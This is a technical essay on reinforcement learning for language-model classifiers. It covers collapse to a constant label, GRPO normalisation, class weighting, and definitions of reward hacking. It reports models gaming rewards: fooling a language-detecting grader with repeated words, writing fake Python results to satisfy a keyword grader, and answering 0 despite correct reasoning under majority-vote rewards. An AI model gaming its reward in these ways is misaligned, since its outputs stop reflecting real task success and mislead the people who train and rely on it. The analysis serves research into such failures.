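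The threshold rule shows how this reward affects the best policy. Let f be the model's average span-F1 when it lists a passage in a text that contains a hallucination. An empty list scores 0 on such a text, so G1 is f. On a clean text, an empty list scores 1 and any other list scores 0, so G0 is 1. The threshold is then 1/(1 + f). At f = 0.5, the model should list a passage only if it assigns a probability of at least 67% to the text containing a hallucination.

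Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO doesn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose a model gives eight answers for a clean text and eight for a text with a hallucination, and half of the answers for each text are empty lists. On the clean text, the empty lists earn 1 and the others earn 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. On the other text, the four lists with passages earn 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while the empty lists earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.27, so each empty list has an advantage of −0.64 and the others average +0.64.

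An empty list therefore gains more on the clean text than it loses on the other one, and its advantage averaged over both texts is +0.18. This happens because the lists with passages also differ from one another in quality, which increases the standard deviation and reduces the effect of their difference from the empty lists.

Su and colleagues measured the advantages of answers from Qwen2.5-7B before training. In all three kinds of text, empty lists had higher average advantages than lists with passages. The difference in difficulty explains this better than the class frequencies do. A large share of clean texts, for which an empty list is right, could raise the average advantage of empty lists. In the training data, 69% of the summaries and 68% of the answers to questions were clean, but only 31% of the descriptions were, and empty lists still had the higher average advantage for descriptions.

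### Rescaling the advantages by class

Su and colleagues rescale the advantages after GRPO's division, because the division would cancel a smaller reward for a correct empty list. Their method, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies all advantages on clean texts by 0.5. They chose this value by testing trained models on validation data. If answers were simply right or wrong, this scaling would lower GRPO's threshold from 1/2 to 1/3.

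When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell. Training with CAPO kept recall steady. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the final CAPO model had higher recall than the final GRPO model (51.2% versus 47.3%), lower precision (62.9% versus 64.9%) and a higher span-F1 (55.9 versus 54.2).

Su and colleagues had already given more weight to texts with hallucinations so that both classes counted equally, which makes class imbalance an unlikely cause of the falling recall. The size of the benefit is less certain. On descriptions, span-F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4, much more than the standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. On summaries, it fell slightly, from 51.2 to 50.9. On answers to questions, recall rose from 52.1% to 56.5%, but the standard deviations were 4.5 and 7.3 points. Su and colleagues don't state how many runs these deviations cover.

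GRPO also didn't turn the model into a constant policy. The original model had a recall of 12.3% when asked to reason first, so even the GRPO version found far more unsupported text than the model did before training. Its recall was about the same as that of a model of the same size after supervised training (47.0%), and its precision was much higher. "Collapse" here refers to a decline later in training from a level that GRPO itself had reached.

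In another experiment, Su and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and multiplied the reward for a correct empty list by a factor γ.

| γ | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 52.3% | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 49.4% | 54.7 |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 45.8% | 53.1 |

The paper states that a higher γ increases recall at the cost of precision, but in its results a higher γ lowers recall and raises precision. This agrees with the threshold rule, which sets the threshold at γ/(γ + f). A smaller γ makes an empty list less rewarding, so the model reports more passages.

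None of these models matched CAPO, but that is too little evidence for Su and colleagues' conclusion that rescaling the reward can't solve the problem. At γ = 0.5 the model did slightly better than ordinary GRPO, and the reward clearly controlled the balance between precision and recall. CAPO's remaining lead of 1.2 points could come from the division by the standard deviation, the limited choice of γ, or chance.

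### A second test of CAPO, and a teacher that gives hints

Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, repeated the comparison with a different model, Qwen3-4B-2507. They first trained it on a third of the RAGTruth training data, using reasoning written by a larger model. They then ran GRPO, CAPO and their own method from the same checkpoint on the remaining data. Their scores combine results for all three kinds of text.

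| Training | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 57.5% | 59.9% | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 66.4% | 55.1% | 60.2 |
| CAPO | 62.2% | 58.7% | 60.4 |
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3 |

The supervised checkpoint makes the effect of GRPO easier to see than in the earlier study. GRPO raised precision by 8.9 points and lowered recall by 4.8. CAPO kept most of the original recall but achieved only slightly more than half of GRPO's gain in precision. Their span-F1 scores were almost the same, averaging 59.75 for CAPO and 59.49 for GRPO over ten rounds of testing for each trained model. The shift between precision and recall appears in both studies, but CAPO's advantage in span-F1 mostly disappears in the second.

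Dong and colleagues also scored the models as classifiers that decide whether a text contains any hallucination. Recall divided by precision is the number of texts a model flags for each text that contains a hallucination. A value of 1 means the model flags the right number of texts, though not necessarily the right ones.

| Training | Summaries | Answers to questions | Descriptions | All texts |
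|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GRPO | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| CAPO | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| SOPO | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

GRPO made the model flag fewer texts of every kind, but the model was still far from giving every text the same label. CAPO restored the total number of flagged texts almost exactly. SOPO flagged nearly as few texts as GRPO, so its higher span-F1 must come mainly from marking passages more accurately.

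SOPO, short for Socratic Guided Policy Optimization, adds a larger language model to the training as a teacher. When the smaller model's answer earns a reward below 0.6, the teacher may point out the faulty step in the reasoning and ask a guiding question. The smaller model can then try again, up to a total of six attempts. The teacher has the correct answer but is instructed not to reveal it. During testing, the smaller model answers without the teacher.

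These hints are meant for groups in which every answer receives no reward. If a hint leads to a partly correct answer, the rewards in the group differ and the model can learn from the example. Dong and colleagues discarded uninformative groups during training, and could use 48.0% of answers with SOPO, compared with 41.3% with GRPO. To discourage the model from waiting for hints, they averaged the reward over all attempts and reduced it by a further 20 percentage points for each extra attempt.

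They apply this reduction before GRPO normalises the rewards, and they criticise methods that rescale advantages afterwards. Normalised advantages in a group add up to zero, which makes the updates less noisy, and changing some of them can break this balance. The concern is justified for a penalty that differs between answers to the same input. It doesn't apply to CAPO's class weight, because the advantages of all answers about one text are multiplied by the same factor and still add up to zero.

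The results show a limit of class weights. Under both GRPO and CAPO, the model's answers became almost completely predictable by the end of training, while SOPO preserved more variety. Multiplying the advantages by a class weight doesn't create new kinds of answers for the model to learn from.

The evidence that SOPO improves span-F1 is fairly strong for the models tested. It led GRPO by 3.85 points in the repeated tests, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 6.57. A version stopped early to use about as much computation as GRPO still led by 3.47 points. However, Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The type of hint also mattered, as the model scored 59.49, no better than GRPO, with the teacher's analysis but no guiding question.

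### Hospital readmissions and legal contracts

Zhou and colleagues' experiment on hospital readmissions more clearly involves class frequencies. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a discharge note and predicts whether the patient will be readmitted. After learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning, it had a macro-F1 of 0.620. Zhou and colleagues then trained it with a version of GRPO that fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from both classes, and macro-F1 rose to 0.652.

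Without the balancing, macro-F1 was 0.586, so reinforcement learning made the classifier worse than it had been after imitation. This model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, while the true rate was 22%. That is 0.27 predicted readmissions for every real one, much further below 1 than the ratio of 0.92 for GRPO on RAGTruth.

The reported figures are enough to roughly estimate the model's errors. In a group of 100 patients, 22 are readmitted and the model flags 6. A macro-F1 of 0.586 means about 4 of the 6 flags are correct. The model catches only about 18% of the readmissions, but its accuracy is about 80%, compared with 78% for a policy that never predicts readmission.

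The unbalanced model may have been close to optimal for its reward. If a correct label earns the same reward for both classes, the model should predict readmission only for patients who are more likely than not to return. Few patients may pass that threshold, because a discharge note can't include a later infection or a fall at home. Two thirds of the model's warnings were right, which is consistent with it flagging mainly these patients. Balancing the batches changed what the training rewarded, and macro-F1 is closer to a measure of that new goal.

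Before balancing, Zhou and colleagues also sample more inputs than they need and discard those on which all answers earn the same reward, since these give no training signal. For a nearly constant policy with s = 0.01 and groups of eight, only one group in 13 contains both labels. Removing the other groups from the batch raises the average push from one positive example from 0.026 to about 0.33, which is not far below the 0.46 at s = 0.5. However, the model has to produce about 13 groups of answers for every group used.

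Without balancing, this filter would also speed up a drift towards the majority class, because it strengthens updates from both classes. Balancing alone would leave most of the batch with no signal once the model had nearly collapsed. Removing only the balancing therefore tests how much the equal class sizes matter, but not how balanced batches would perform without the filter.

The imitation stage could also have contributed to the preference for "no readmission". Zhou and colleagues gave the larger model up to four attempts at each note and excluded the note from imitation training if every attempt was wrong. If readmissions were harder to predict, this would have removed a larger share of them, making the rare class even rarer. The drop in macro-F1 after reinforcement learning suggests that any such preference grew during that stage.

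The same change did no comparable harm on ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The smallest class makes up 11% of the examples, half the share that readmitted patients make up in the readmission task. If rarity alone determined the outcome, the contract model should have been at greater risk.

One explanation is that contracts give stronger evidence about the label than discharge notes do. A capable reader can usually be nearly certain of a contract's label by checking whether it contains the relevant clause. The posterior is then close to 0 or 1 for most examples, so GRPO pushes towards the right label, however rare it is. A discharge note leaves much more doubt, so the predicted label depends more on how frequent each class is.

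The results on RAGTruth suggest a similar pattern. From the supervised checkpoint to the GRPO model, recall at the level of whole texts fell by 11.3 points for summaries, 8.1 for answers to questions and 2.8 for descriptions. The drop was smallest for the descriptions, 69% of which contained hallucinations in the training data, compared with 31% of the summaries and 32% of the answers. But the descriptions also had by far the highest scores before reinforcement learning, so the smaller drop could be due to their class frequencies, the clarity of their evidence or both.

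In theory, a model trained from scratch can collapse even when the input contains perfect evidence, because it can drift towards the majority class before it learns to use that evidence. This is less likely in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who started from a model that already performed the task. Collapse can also occur without class imbalance, as it did on the vulnerability data, which had equal classes. For a model that can already use its inputs, the most plausible condition for collapse is that many examples remain uncertain and one label yields a higher average reward on them. Unequal class frequencies can create this difference in reward, and so can a difference between labels in how hard it is to get the full reward.

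The readmission and contract data can't establish this condition, because they also differ in the number of classes, the length of the texts and the initial accuracy. A better test would keep the contracts and the class frequencies fixed and delete the decisive clause from a growing share of the examples. If weak evidence matters, the unbalanced model should give the rare label less often as more clauses are deleted, even on contracts that still have the clause. A decline only on contracts without the clause would be the correct response to missing information.

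### Rewarding a stated confidence

The remaining approach is to reward the model based on its stated confidence as well as its answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked language models to give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. They found that this made the stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the share of right answers. Their tasks were mainly question answering and mathematics, so the experiments don't test collapse onto a frequent class.

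Under the formula, if a label has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². This reward is highest for the more likely label, so the threshold for choosing between two labels is still 1/2. In the fraud example with a single alarm, the classifier should call every transfer legitimate, just as it should with rewards of +1 and −1. But it should state a confidence of 0.998 when there is no alarm and 0.861 when there is one. A bank could use the lower confidence to select transfers for inspection.

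The model's confidences therefore show what it has learned even when it always gives the same label. They also give training more information, because eight answers with the same label but different confidences receive different rewards, so the group still contributes to the update.

Ordinary GRPO can undermine this reward, however. Suppose all answers to an input give the same label and differ only slightly in their stated confidence c. If the label is right, raising the confidence by a small amount d increases the reward by about 2(1 − c)d. If the label is wrong, the same change lowers the reward by about 2cd. When the label is right with probability p, the average change in reward is about 2(p − c)d, which is zero when c = p.

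Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factors 2(1 − c) and 2c, because they multiply all differences in the group equally. The remaining update to the confidence is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. GRPO therefore raises the stated confidence towards 1 whenever the label is more likely right than wrong, even if the confidence is already too high. In the fraud example, the model would become fully confident that every transfer is legitimate, including those with an alarm. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, because the update then keeps the sizes of the gains and losses.

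## Whether this is specification gaming

A fraud detector may call every transfer legitimate for one of three reasons. This constant policy may earn the most reward even though the designer would prefer another. It may be the right policy, because the available evidence never justifies an alarm given the true costs of missed fraud and false alarms. Or training may have stalled before it reached a policy that earns more reward.

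| Cause | Best policy under the training reward | Best policy under the designer's costs | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Constant | Not constant | Different rewards or class mix |
| Weak evidence | Constant | Constant | More informative inputs |
| Stalled training | Not constant | Usually not constant | A different algorithm, starting model or amount of exploration |

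The labels alone aren't enough to identify the cause, and misidentifying it leads to the wrong fix. A better training algorithm can fix stalled training, but if the reward is misspecified, it only reaches the unwanted policy sooner.

### A pit that only looks like a loophole

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates a misspecified reward from stalled training in a task small enough to solve exactly. An agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal gives +10, falling into either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.1. Future rewards are discounted by 5% per step. Jueng then replaces the penalty for falling into a pit with a positive reward.

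With a pit reward of +5, the Q-learning agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. It was doing badly even by the edited reward. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and is worth 6.38 at the start, while the nearest pit is four steps away and is worth only 0.857 × 5 − 0.285, or about 4.0. Jueng at first read this as reward hacking, but now thinks the agent rarely gets far enough to discover the goal because the pit is closer and ends the episode.

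The pit becomes the better destination when its reward R is above about 7.77, because 0.857R − 0.285 then exceeds 6.38. At R = +20, the pit is worth 16.86. The agent again went there in all ten runs, but this time that was the best policy for the reward it had.

Comparing the agent with the best policy proves that training stalled at +5, but not that too little exploration was the reason. Repeating those runs with more random moves would test this explanation. There is some reason to expect a difference, because agents that moved entirely at random during training still learned the route to the goal with the original rewards.

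### Tests for a classifier

Jueng could calculate the best policy, but for a real classifier nobody knows the true posteriors. Developers can instead use a supervised model as a benchmark. They train it with cross-entropy on the same inputs, convert its probabilities into labels with the threshold rule, and measure its average reward on new examples. They then compare that average with the average rewards of the collapsed classifier and each constant policy.

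If the supervised model earns more reward than the collapsed classifier, training stalled, because the same inputs allowed a better policy. If it doesn't, the developers repeat the comparison using the true costs of errors and the decision threshold those costs imply. If the supervised model then does better, this points to a misspecified reward. If the constant policy still does at least as well, the inputs probably contain too little evidence to improve on it, although a better supervised model could show otherwise.

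The table applies the test to a detector that labels everything "negative" after training with rewards of +1 and −1 on data with 1% fraud. In each pair of numbers, "always negative" comes before the slash and the supervised model after it. (The true values again use +1 and −1 for frauds and scale down the rewards for legitimate transfers.)

| Evidence | True cost of a miss, in false alarms | Training reward | True value | Cause |
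|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm (80% and 5%) | 99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0 / 0.015 | Misspecified reward |
| One alarm (80% and 5%) | 3 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.32 / 0.32 | Weak evidence |
| A feature that identifies every fraud | 99 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.02 | Stalled training |

With rare classes, this comparison needs a lot of test data. The cautious policy in Drummond and Holte's bell-curve model earned 0.984, against 0.98 for "always negative". On 1,000 transfers it would raise only about four alarms, and its lead would be one standard error. On 10,000 transfers the lead would be about three standard errors.

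The developers can check the diagnosis by changing one part of the training at a time, starting with the reward. If the reward is responsible, the policy should leave the constant label near the weight that the threshold rule predicts. In the single-alarm example, this happens once λ falls below 0.16. (Under GRPO, this works only if the weight comes after the normalisation.)

Sampling is harder to isolate, because balancing the batches also changes which policy is best. To keep the objective fixed, the developers can draw equal numbers of frauds and legitimate transfers, then multiply the updates from frauds by 0.02 and the others by 1.98. The average update stays the same, but it is computed from 50 times as many frauds and is less noisy. If the detector now finds frauds, noise was preventing it from learning to do so. If it collapses again, the average update itself pushes it towards answering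 "negative".

To check whether poor exploration caused the collapse, the most informative test is probably to restart training from a model that already finds frauds, with the same reward and data. If the model keeps finding them and earns more reward than the collapsed one, the earlier run had stalled. If it drifts back to the constant label, the objective favours that label. In a similar hospital experiment by Zhou and colleagues, unbalanced training made a model that could already predict some readmissions give fewer warnings. Its accuracy probably ended slightly above that of a model that never warns, so the reward is a better explanation than a stall.

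With λ = 1/99 and the single alarm, GRPO's normalisation leads to "always negative" even though the supervised model earns more reward, so the result counts as a stall under the test. But neither longer training nor a better starting model would help, because GRPO is effectively maximising a different objective.

### When a mediocre answer stops progress

A reward that exactly matches the designer's wishes can also stall training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that answers with mediocre reward can attract probability and hold a policy near them for an arbitrarily long time. They study a policy-gradient learner with exact gradients and a single input. In the simplest version, an answer's score in the policy changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

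Suppose that a model gives a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 0.69, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) with probability 0.30, and the best one (reward 1) with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the push towards the best answer is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, twelve times smaller. If the designer gives the mediocre answer no reward, the average falls to 0.01 and only the best answer gains. The push towards it also rises slightly, to 0.0099. (The probabilities are invented.)

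This trap requires some form of partial credit, so it doesn't arise when a plain two-label answer is either right or wrong. In vulnerability detection, a designer might try to stop a model from always answering "safe" by giving it half the reward when it recognises vulnerable code but names the wrong type of weakness. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt when the starting model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. The designer could then replace a detector that reports nothing with one that reports vulnerabilities but never learns to identify their type.

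Their result also shows that an inaccurate reward isn't always harmful. Withholding credit for a mediocre answer misstates its value but can speed up learning. An error in the reward can also be harmless, such as when it affects an answer the starting model almost never gives. So a designer shouldn't judge a reward only by how closely it matches the answers' true value.

### What the definitions require

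Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so by their standard a stalled classifier isn't gaming anything. But their "task specification" includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, and the share of frauds in the training data is part of the environment. A designer who wants good performance on both classes but trains on data with 1% fraud has therefore misspecified the task, even though rewards of +1 and −1 look neutral. GRPO's division is harder to categorize because it is part of the algorithm but changes which policy is best.

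Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions instead of classifying a behaviour. Let J1 be a policy's average reward under the training reward and J2 its average under the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the training reward but lowers the true value. In the 1% example, suppose the training reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the true reward uses λ = 1/99. Switching from the detector to "always negative" raises the training reward from 0.897 to 0.98 and lowers the true value from 0.015 to 0, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

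Almost any mistake in the relative weights has this effect. As in the comparison of a detector with "always negative", a change to a policy pays if it raises the true-positive and false-positive rates in a ratio above

k = (1 − b) G0 / (b G1).

If two reward tables have different values of k and the inputs carry some information about the class, some change to the policy has a ratio between those two values, so it increases one average reward and reduces the other. Only tables with the same threshold avoid this. This is a special case of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They proved that, over all probabilistic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one assigns every policy the same value.

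Inputs that carry no information about the class are an exception. Every policy then has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Training for plain accuracy still produces the "always negative" policy, but this doesn't lower balanced accuracy.

The definition is strict enough to count differences that may not matter. With the single alarm, the best policy is to follow it at both λ = 1/50 and λ = 1/99, yet the two rewards form a hackable pair because they rank two other policies in opposite orders. Flagging every transfer that raises the alarm and 60% of the rest beats "always negative" at λ = 1/99 and loses to it at λ = 1/50. The two rewards no longer conflict if the designer only has to choose among the detector and the two constant policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A hackable pair shows only that training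 could make things worse.

Skalse and colleagues also don't require training to reach the best policy for the reward, because reinforcement learning often doesn't, and this puts them at odds with Jueng's diagnosis. An agent that walks back and forth forever earns −2 under both the original reward and the edited one, which gives +5 for the pit. Walking into the pit raises the edited reward to 4.0 and lowers the original to about −8.9. The two rewards are therefore a hackable pair, and the agent learned the kind of behaviour that Skalse and colleagues worry about. Because a better policy was available under the edited reward, Jueng doesn't call this reward hacking. They disagree about whether unwanted behaviour must be optimal to count as reward hacking, or only better rewarded than the behaviour it replaced.

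*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a third standard, for training rewards that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a training reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the base policy.

If the fraud detector is the base policy, the training and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.15 over its answers. "Always negative" is the best policy for the training reward, but its true value is 0, below the detector's 0.015, so the reward is hackable. If the base policy is a coin-flipping classifier instead, both policies have a true value of 0, so the reward is not hackable. The method suits language models better than models trained from scratch, because a language model's checkpoint before reinforcement learning is a natural base policy.

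### Gaming, imbalance or failed optimisation

Li and colleagues call their collapsed vulnerability detector a case of reward hacking because it avoided the difficult task of naming the right type of weakness. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a robot rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face. The designer wanted the robot to stack the red block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over, which was easier.

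The comparison is imperfect because flipping the block earned a reward meant for a different result, whereas "always safe" earns its reward only on functions that really are safe and loses on all the vulnerable ones. In the fraud example, too, the reward scores each answer correctly, and the only problem is the relative weight given to frauds and legitimate transfers. The reward for naming the type is a better candidate for misspecification, because it treats "vulnerable, wrong type" as no better than "safe", although most security teams would rather have an alert with the wrong category than no alert.

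*From SFT to RL* warns that a model can also earn such a reward through flawed reasoning, by guessing a common vulnerability type such as a buffer overflow. If that type is acceptable for a share m of the vulnerable functions, always guessing it earns m − 1 on average on balanced data, while always answering "safe" earns 0. But a model that already suspects a vulnerability can raise its chance q of naming the right type by guessing the most common one. This increases the expected reward for reporting a vulnerability, so it partly counteracts the shortcut of always answering "safe".

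One argument for calling the failure "class imbalance" is that the same behaviour appears in supervised learning, where no agent is seeking reward, as in Elkan's decision trees. The term also helps developers find known remedies, such as a lower threshold or balanced batches. It fits Li and colleagues' experiment less well, because their classes were equally frequent.

That experiment may also have been a failure of optimisation. Li and colleagues write that the model learned to call everything safe to maximise its reward, but they don't compare its reward with what a thresholded supervised model would earn. If "always safe" earned the highest reward this model could achieve, their term is justified, because they clearly wanted something else. If the model could have learned a better policy, the run looks more like Jueng's agent at +5. The case that the hospital model maximised its reward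 is stronger, but that reward was accuracy. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whether anyone had told the model's designers to expect more than accuracy from it.

### Whether greater capability helps

If the failure is specification gaming, more capable models might show it more often. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea with nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the agents' network size and, in some tasks, the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped suddenly when the network passed a certain size.

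In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the motorway drove faster, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

A classifier that gives every input the same label may instead do so less as capability increases. Better evidence, or a larger network that extracts more from the same evidence, can raise some posteriors above t, and the classifier then earns more reward by flagging those inputs. Additional code had this effect on Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' Linux example, although the code was added to the prompt and the training did not change.

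Leaving the constant policy also improves the true result if the reward merely undervalues the rare class. In that case, the threshold for the true costs, t′, is below t. A classifier that follows the training reward perfectly flags only inputs whose posterior is above t, and so also above t′, which means each flag is worth raising. By the true costs, the classifier can therefore do no worse than "always negative".

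This guarantee covers only the comparison with the constant policy. Suppose a detector with t = 1/2 sees 100 transfers that each have a 60% chance of being fraudulent. It flags all of them and catches 60 frauds. With better evidence, it can separate them into 50 transfers with an 80% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. It then flags only the first 50, so it avoids 30 false alarms but misses 20 more frauds. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but if a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the result is much worse. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern of higher training reward and lower true reward.

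A more capable detector can also do worse than the constant policy. If the reward overvalues the rare class, t lies below t′, and better evidence may lead the detector to flag transfers whose posteriors fall between the two. It then raises alarms that cost more than they are worth, whereas before it correctly raised none. In the episode task with a deduction for every answer, the agent earned more by missing frauds it had recognised, and better evidence doesn't reduce that incentive. A network that learns a shared bias long before it learns useful features may also stall, however informative its inputs are.

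In their closest test, Pan and colleagues gave an agent better information about an epidemic by increasing the rate of random testing. The agent earned about the same training reward and a slightly lower true reward. That training reward left out the political cost of restrictions, whereas the reward of a classifier with the wrong class weights includes all the relevant outcomes in the wrong proportions. Pan and colleagues call this second kind of error misweighting. It reduced the true reward in one of their four misweighting cases, compared with four of the five other cases, but there are too few cases to establish a difference. One of the other three misweightings, in the video game, also reduced the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

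In another version of the game, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents instead exploited a bug that kept their plane at the start of the level. A direct test for classifiers would train several model sizes with the reward for naming the type of weakness and record how often each reports a vulnerability. If models always answer "safe" because their evidence is weak, the larger ones should be the first to stop giving that answer.

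### Graders that err in one direction

In the cases so far, the training program had the correct label. When another model or a program grades the answers, its errors become part of the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding deliberate errors to a grader for sums of decimal numbers. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a variant of GRPO. When the grader made no errors, the share of correct answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

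Moderate random grading errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the grader consistently rejected right answers of a certain form. In an extreme version, it rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector fail. Both then learned arithmetic.

Wrong answers that the grader consistently accepted did more damage. When the grader accepted any number close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and stopped improving.

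In other runs, the grader accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning and plateaued. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result, and the share of right answers fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the starting model used the word and whether responses containing it tended to be right.

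The result closest to a constant label came from halving the range of errors the grader accepted, so that the only wrong answers it accepted were slightly above the right number, or only those slightly below it. The grader made fewer mistakes than when it accepted errors on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues infer that the grader pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

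The threshold rule gives a similar result for labels. Suppose that a grader wrongly accepts a share e of the "safe" answers on vulnerable code, with rewards of +1 and −1. The gap for vulnerable code shrinks to 2(1 − e), and the threshold becomes

t = 1 / (2 − e).

At e = 0.5, the model should report a vulnerability only when it is at least 67% sure. If the grader also accepts half of the false alarms, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks equally for both classes, and the threshold returns to 50%. The second grader therefore leaves the best labels unchanged despite making more errors, while the first favours "safe". One-sided errors like the first grader's are easy to imagine in practice, since a grader that overlooks a flaw will accept the answer "safe".

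Egashira and colleagues found that occasional checks with a faultless grader helped. One check every ten steps was enough to prevent most of the plateau, but when training had been collapsing, they needed one every second step. In most cases, the models kept the behaviour that satisfied the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Rewarding the model's most common answer

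Some developers avoid the need for a grader by using the model's most common answer as the label. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model answers a question several times and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. This can help when the most common answer is usually right. But a model could also earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematical problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, because its answers would always match.

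With two labels, the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability of one of them on a given input. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that with three answers per vote and a plain policy gradient, the log-odds of that label drift at the rate

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift for a classifier with known labels has the same form, but with the base rate b in the final bracket. Voting replaces the base rate with the policy's own preference. A label with a probability of 0.55 therefore becomes more probable even if it is wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for any odd number of votes, the probability of the currently favoured answer grows and an even split is unstable.

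*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found across several benchmarks that the majority answer is wrong more often on hard questions. When it is wrong, training discourages the right answer, which makes that answer less likely to win the next vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tracked this process on multiple-choice questions with three language models. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

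When two answers start nearly tied, chance in the first few votes may put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In a simulated example by Hwang and colleagues, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. If a developer repeats such a run and gets a different constant label, the difference may be due to chance alone.

A policy can entrench a separate answer for each question without becoming constant. Ding attributes the collapse to a single answer to parameters that all questions share, such as a general bias towards one answer. With N questions, each question's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared bias receives the signal from all of them. More questions therefore give the bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Above a critical number of questions, the policy ends up giving the same answer to all of them.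 The voted reward approaches 1, and accuracy falls to the share of questions for which that answer is right.

In Ding's simulations, training changed from stable to collapsing when λ²NG was about 2.6. N is the number of questions, λ is the strength of the shared bias (not a class weight), and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answer to each question a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51, so with λ = 0.1 the change occurs at roughly 500 questions. If that probability starts above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks and the model doesn't collapse. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently failed with 512 or more.

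Tests on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, support the mechanism more than the exact forecasts. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But Ding found that predictions from the untrained network were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for using all the answers equally often across a batch stopped the drift to one label but did not preserve accuracy, because the network learned another shared pattern unrelated to the task.

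Voting doesn't always fail in this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when voted rewards can replace verified ones, and looks for errors shared by many questions in a batch. In Hwang and colleagues' summary, the paper's explanation is that inconsistent errors on different questions cancel out. Mathematical problems offer many ways to be wrong, so the errors may well be inconsistent. A two-label classifier that leans towards "safe" makes most of its errors in the same direction, which should make voting riskier for it.

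*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows the end state in a language model. After 846 steps of voting on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after correctly deriving the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward of 1.0.

The model's reasoning already contained the right answer, so weak evidence can't explain why it gave the same answer every time. Training also hadn't stalled below a better-rewarded policy, because the constant policy earned 1.0, the maximum reward. A model that answered every question correctly on every attempt would earn the same amount, so the reward creates no incentive to move from one policy to the other.
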